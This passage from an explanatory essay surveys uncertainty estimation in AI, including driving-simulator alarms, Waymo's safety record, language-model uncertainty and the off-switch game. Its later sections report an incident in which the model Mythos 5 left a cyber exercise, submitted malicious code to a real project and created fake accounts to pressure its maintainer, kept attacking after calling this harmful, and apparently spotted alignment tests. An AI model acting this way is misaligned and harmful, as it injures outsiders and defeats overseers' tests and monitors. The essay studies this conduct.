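where P(error) is the probability that the winning label is wrong and K is the number of classes. Take two predictions with the same confidence, one 95% likely to be right and the other 40%. With α = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the push is about 0.095 on the first and 0.040 on the second. Smoothing thus lowers the score of the good answer more than twice as hard, and the bad answer rises in the ranking.

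The remedy, which Cattelan and Silva had proposed earlier, needs no retraining. Engineers divide the highest raw score by the overall size of the scores (the square root of the sum of their squares) and use the result in place of the network's probability. In a three-label network like the one in Franchi's dog story, scores of 4, 1 and 1 give "dog" a probability of 91%, and so do scores of 7, 4 and 4, but the division gives 0.94 for the first set and 0.78 for the second. In smoothed networks, wrong answers tend to have higher top scores than right answers with the same probability, so the division moves them down the ranking. It brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones, which it barely affected.

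The repaired score gives a better ranking but is no longer a probability, so engineers would have to calibrate it again for a decision like the one about braking. The paper did not measure calibration, so the contrast between better calibration and worse warnings rests partly on the earlier studies. Still, the paper is good evidence that a team could follow a standard training recipe, see accuracy improve, and end up with a network whose confidence is useless at strict error limits.

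### From a warning to an avoided crash

None of these experiments involved a moving car. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht, engineers in the car industry, object to the kind of claim that MUAD makes. They quote a paper that calls uncertainty estimates a "prerequisite" for using neural networks in safety-critical applications, and reply that the link to safety is mostly a "gut feeling". They argue that safety is a property of the whole vehicle, so nobody can make a neural network safe on its own.

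Aravantinos and Schlicht treat an uncertainty estimate as a fault detector. Engineers first list the faults that matter, such as "pedestrian mistaken for a car", then set a threshold for raising the alarm and decide how the vehicle will react. Finally, they measure what share of the faults the alarm catches, which the car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, calls diagnostic coverage. Aravantinos and Schlicht think this approach would be more useful than checking whether a reported 0.8 really means 80%. If they are right, safety requires a good alarm, and calibration is only one way to build it.

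Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, measured something close to this in a driving simulator. Their car used Nvidia's DAVE-2, a small network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. They trained it on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving and measured its uncertainty as the spread of steering angles across an ensemble of networks or across repeated runs with MC dropout. They then recorded the uncertainty during a normal sunny drive and set the alarm threshold at a level it would rarely exceed in those conditions. Finally, they tested whether the alarm could predict 265 failures, in which the car left the track because of bad weather or because they had deliberately used a badly trained network.

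The alarm counted as successful if it came one to three seconds before the failure. The table gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of failures that an alarm preceded), averaged over the three warning times. SelfOracle is an older monitor that does not use the driving network and checks only whether the camera image resembles the training images.

| Precision / recall | 5 networks | 50 networks | SelfOracle |
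|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 42% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 72% / 95% |
| Moderate weather | 91% / 89% | 91% / 90% | 44% / 84% |
| Badly trained network | 100% / 92% | 98% / 93% | 65% / 57% |

Ensembles clearly predict failures in this simulator, even in bad weather, where MUAD's ensembles helped little. Perhaps it is easier to raise an alarm for a whole scene than to score confidence for each pixel. MC dropout also caught most failures, but on average more than 60% of its alarms were false.

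In extreme weather, more than half of the small ensemble's alarms were false, so the abstract is too generous in claiming that deep ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks. SelfOracle balanced precision and recall better in those conditions, even on the paper's own combined score, which gives recall far more weight. Only the 50-network ensemble beat SelfOracle in all three conditions. An ensemble that large is practical when each network is 4.7 megabytes, but it would not be with modern perception networks. SelfOracle's result matters more than the ensembles' wins elsewhere for judging whether calibrated uncertainty is necessary, because SelfOracle does not measure the driving network's uncertainty.

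False alarms would be a problem in good weather too. The threshold for the five-network ensemble allows an expected false-alarm rate of 0.1% in normal conditions, which Grewal and colleagues describe as negligible. If the monitor checks once a second, that is one false alarm about every 17 minutes. A driver could ignore a warning light that came on that often, but a taxi that braked hard every 17 minutes would annoy its passengers and endanger the people behind it. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but risk missing more failures.

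The researchers also tested the alarm without connecting it to the brakes, so the study does not show that it would have prevented any failures. They cite earlier work suggesting that three seconds' warning is enough at 30 mph, the car's top speed, but in moderate weather the small ensemble caught only 70% of failures three seconds ahead, though it caught all of them one second ahead. The simulated car only had to stay on the track, with no pedestrians to avoid.

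Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, study something closer to a complete driving system. They argue that the meaning of an uncertainty estimate depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Their method sets a limit on the probability of a bad outcome for the whole system, then works backwards to the requirements that one component's uncertainty estimate must meet. The driving system in their case study predicts how other road users will move, plans a route and controls the car. However, it uses recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, and the analysis treats each decision separately, so a cautious choice cannot change what happens next. The uncertainty is also about where other road users will go, not what the camera has seen. A direct test of step 4 in Franchi's argument would run the same car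 through the same dangerous scenes with and without an uncertainty-triggered response, and count both collisions and needless stops.

### What driverless taxis show

Driverless taxis already carry passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

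Those are the company's own figures, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

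This supports a serious objection to the strong claim. A company can combine cameras with radar and laser scanners, so that one sensor catches what another misses. It can restrict its cars to streets and conditions it has tested thoroughly, and compare their crashes with those of human drivers. If the result is far fewer injuries, the cars are safe enough to deploy, whether or not anyone has published a calibration curve. Waymo itself calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and judges readiness with a broader set of methods, its Safety Case. It has published a good safety record without publishing the quality of its uncertainty estimates, but its software may well use calibrated probabilities internally, so the record doesn't prove that a car can do without them.

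The law does not settle the matter in Franchi's favour either. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not mention calibration, and the Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate legislation. ISO 21448 is the technical standard closest to Franchi's concern, because it covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system cannot cope with the situation. According to Grewal and colleagues, the causes of failure it covers include unknown external conditions and uncertain behaviour inside the system. That gives engineers a reason to monitor uncertainty but does not oblige them to calibrate it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's safety work to AI components.

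One can construct a reply to the objection from step 1 of Franchi's argument. A crash record reflects the conditions in which the cars have driven, and is weak evidence about new ones. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that some kind of weather accounts for one mile in 10,000. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would then include about 27,000 miles of it. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes over that distance is 0.11. Even if Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers in such weather, the expected number would be only about one, too few to notice in the overall figures.

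Waymo's human benchmarks, for example, are for surface streets, so they could not show how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes. In June 2026 the company recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision. California's motor vehicle department banned the cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

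A second recall on the same day followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer, but then something briefly blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The US road-safety regulator is also investigating whether a 2025 software update fixed another fault that led the cars to drive past stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of these cases occurred after Waymo said it had installed the update.

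These incidents support the reply's claim about crash records better than they support calibrated uncertainty as the solution. Cones, signs, police officers and school buses are familiar objects, unlike the boar. The cars may have recognised them all and still misjudged what to do, and then even a perfect confidence score for each label would not have revealed the problem. Or the software may have produced a high uncertainty estimate that the planner didn't use. The public accounts don't establish which happened. Waymo's interim remedy for the closed lanes, taking its cars off the freeway, would work in either case.

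## How does his argument compare with other concerns in AI safety?

AI safety researchers have shared Franchi's worry for at least a decade. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, named five problems, one of which is robustness to distribution shift. They ask how a system can recognise that its surroundings differ from those it trained in, and behave sensibly once it has. Their running example is a cleaning robot whose habits from an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. They also make Franchi's argument with a medical example, in which a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no human checks the case. Reward hacking, another of the five problems, differs from Franchi's concern because the system finds a way to score well without doing the job, and knowing more about the world may only help it do so.

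In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) classify anomaly detection and calibration as monitoring problems, separate from alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the right aims. They discuss calibration alongside honesty because both concern whether a model's output represents what is going on inside it. A model can still be honest but badly calibrated, for example if its output accurately reflects an internal confidence of 99% but it is right only half the time.

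The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classifies both reliability failures and loss of control as malfunctions. It covers general-purpose AI, so its examples are invented facts and faulty code rather than vision errors such as missed pedestrians. It describes reliability failures as more dangerous in AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, because people have less chance to step in before the damage is done.

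### From street scenes to generated pictures and text

Franchi's workshop took up generative AI in 2025, and his recent papers show how the problem arises there. An image generator gives no probability that its picture matches what the user asked for. Comparing several pictures doesn't help much, because two good pictures of a zebra can differ in every pixel.

Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024) present a method called PUNC in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*. A generator draws a picture from a prompt, a second model describes the picture, and a program compares the description with the prompt. If the description lacks things that were in the prompt, the paper counts this as epistemic uncertainty, because the generator probably had not learned to draw them. If the description includes details that were not in the prompt, the paper counts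 this as aleatoric uncertainty, because the prompt left them open.

Franchi and his co-authors tested PUNC on four generators, using detailed prompts about everyday objects as the familiar case. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that an unusual prompt gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. On average, PUNC scored 0.91 for prompts about microscope images, compared with 0.66 for the best older method. For aerial and satellite images, it scored 0.89 against 0.85, but for textures it scored 0.57 against 0.73. They suspect that the generators may have been trained on textures, which would make those prompts familiar too.

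PUNC scored a perfect 1.00 on vague prompts, such as "An image of" followed by a single noun, but prompt length alone might have produced this result. The word-matching method measures how much of the description already appears in the prompt, and a prompt of four or five words can never account for much of a long description. With misspelled prompts, the same method scored 0.34, worse than chance, while a comparison based on meaning scored 0.74. All these tests check whether a prompt is unusual, not whether the picture is wrong. PUNC also depends on the describing model to recognise what the generator drew.

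The usual way to measure uncertainty in models that answer questions in words is to ask the same question many times and check how much the answers disagree. If a model answers "It's Paris" ten times and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" ten times, the entropy is 0 when a program counts these as the same answer. If the program counts them as different, the entropy is 1 bit, which suggests uncertainty even though all 20 answers agree.

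Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this comparison of answers is the weak point of the approach. Standard tools for judging whether one sentence implies another gave pairs like the two Paris answers an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose tools for comparing sentences made the opposite mistake, giving 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the one fact that mattered. The researchers trained a replacement on answers from a single language model, which a second model had marked right or wrong. They treated two right answers to the same question as equivalent, and a right and a wrong answer as not equivalent. This trained the replacement to compare the facts in the answers and ignore the phrasing.

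They then put it into seven existing methods and tested each on 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them involving questions about images. It improved the AUROC, here the probability that a wrong answer looks more uncertain than a right one, in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best version averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier method. Calibration improved less evenly. For one of the stronger methods, the ECE averaged over the six datasets fell only from 0.146 to 0.142, even after a correction fitted on separate data.

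These methods miss a mistake that every answer shares, as MUAD's ensembles do in fog. Hoche and colleagues report that their tool correctly groups identical false answers, so a model that wrongly answers "Madrid" 20 times still looks certain. Franchi and several co-authors accept the general point in the title of a May 2026 position paper, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*.

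### Why a model might guess anyway

A better estimate of uncertainty helps only if the model is rewarded for using it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly OpenAI researchers, argue that models usually aren't. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points more than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and developers train their models to do well on such tests.

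Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point and should decline to answer, although under ordinary marking it would have expected to gain 0.8.

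Franchi says that networks lack a reliable measure of their own uncertainty, whereas Kalai and colleagues describe models that may have a fair measure but learn to ignore it. They reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4, an older model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning. The two remedies are complementary, because a model must be able to tell 80% confidence from 95% to use a confidence threshold, and Franchi's estimates are useless if it has learned to always answer.

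The paper also proves that calibration does not prevent errors on facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. A calibrated model fresh from its initial training must make errors on such facts at a rate of roughly at least the share that appeared only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, it will get about 20% or more wrong. Calibration in this proof concerns the probabilities of whole texts and is a weaker condition than a low ECE. Still, the model can avoid these errors by abstaining, which calibration alone does not make it do.

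### Two larger roles for uncertainty

Bengio wants to use uncertainty to block harmful actions as well as to flag doubtful answers. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a predictor, separate from the agent, that weighs many theories of how the world works by the evidence and blocks an action if it might cause harm. The predictor relies on a plausible theory that predicts a high risk of harm, rather than averaging over all the theories as a Bayesian predictor normally would. In one version, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate of harm to decide whether to block the action.

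We can add invented numbers to Franchi's example of the bend in the road. One theory, with a probability of 94%, is that the dark shape ahead is a shadow, and driving on carries a 0.1% risk of harm. The other, with a probability of 6%, is that it is an animal, and the risk is 50%. The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 3.1%, so a car that used the average would drive on if the limit were 5%. The cautious predictor instead uses the risk from the theory with the larger product of probability and risk. That product is 0.00094 for the shadow and 0.03 for the animal, so a car using the cautious predictor would treat the risk as 50% and brake.

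The rule causes needless stops, and its guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those considered. If none of the theories includes an animal, pessimism does not protect against one. The same kind of predictor is central to Bengio's later proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell focuses on a different kind of uncertainty. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine should be unsure what people want, because it then has a reason to let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, expresses this idea mathematically. For example, a machine might think there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, and switching itself off has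 a value of 0. If the machine waits and the user allows only good plans, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so it does best by leaving the decision to the user.

The gain disappears once the machine is certain, and shrinks if the user makes mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that a machine with a wrong model of human preferences may become confident and stop obeying. This could be called overconfidence about goals, and it is where Russell's concern comes closest to Franchi's. But reducing the two kinds of uncertainty requires different evidence. More pictures of boars would help a car recognise one, but it would need evidence about its passengers' preferences to determine whether they would rather hit the boar or risk the ditch.

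### A model that could say the act was harmful

In Franchi's stories the network fails because it does not recognise what is in front of it. Alignment researchers also study systems that can recognise a harm and cause it anyway. In a recent case, from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off.

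Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

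During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This could be the same kind of mistake as in Franchi's car and dog example, with a real person labelled as simulated. If the mistaken label caused the attack, correcting the label should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from each edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

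After about four factual additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Its attacks did not become rarer, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their conduct was clear in just three of them, including Mythos 5.

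It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 "knew" it was doing harm. The model's answers to direct questions and its written reasoning may not reflect what guided it during a task. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours a conclusion because it allows the task to be finished. For instance, Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was itself an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. All the plainly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

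### What calibrated uncertainty could have changed

A better estimate of uncertainty inside Mythos 5 would probably not have helped much. The model could have estimated more accurately whether the maintainer was real, but on this evidence that estimate was not controlling the attack. Step 4 of Franchi's argument assumes that the system will act on its doubts. A car's engineers can write that rule into the braking software, but nobody wrote an equivalent rule linking Mythos 5's judgement of harm to its next command.

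However, a calibration test might have given warning. Errors that all fall on the convenient side are a systematic bias. Testers could look for this bias by asking a model, partway through many tasks, how likely it is that a target is real, and comparing its answers with the truth. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this, so testers who asked only at the start would have missed some of the problem.

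An uncertainty estimate from outside Mythos 5 could also have stopped the attack. If a separate predictor like Bengio's had given the maintainer even a 5% chance of being real, a rule against any attack with more than a 1% risk of hurting an outsider would have blocked the submission, whatever Mythos 5 had concluded. The predictor would need to assess the evidence independently. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's bad reasoning would have made it seem justified. SelfOracle, a driving monitor, has the necessary kind of independence because it checks camera images without consulting the driving network.

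The simplest protection was to block internet access, which required no probabilities. If AISI had done so, the model could not have reached the maintainer, however wrong or reckless it was. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

Testing is also harder here than it is for a segmentation network, which may do badly in fog but doesn't change its behavior because it has detected a test. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the later Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also identified the scenarios as possible alignment tests much more often, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the drop comes from better alignment.

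Franchi did not set out to solve this problem, so leaving it unsolved is not a fault in his work. His website lists his group's topics, which include uncertainty, explainable AI, prompt injection, cybersecurity and deepfake detection. It contains no statement about misaligned or superintelligent AI, but that doesn't show what he thinks about either.

His post at AMIAD raises questions that neither calibration nor alignment can answer. *Bertrand Rondepierre*, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' interview with AMIAD's head, describes the agency's mission as speeding up the use of AI in the armed forces, including in weapons systems. Franchi's website does not connect his group's work to any particular weapon. A targeting system might report a 97% chance that a vehicle is military and be right in 97% of such cases. Whether anyone may fire on that basis would be a matter of law and ethics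 even if the figure were 100%, and so is the question of who is responsible for the other 3%.
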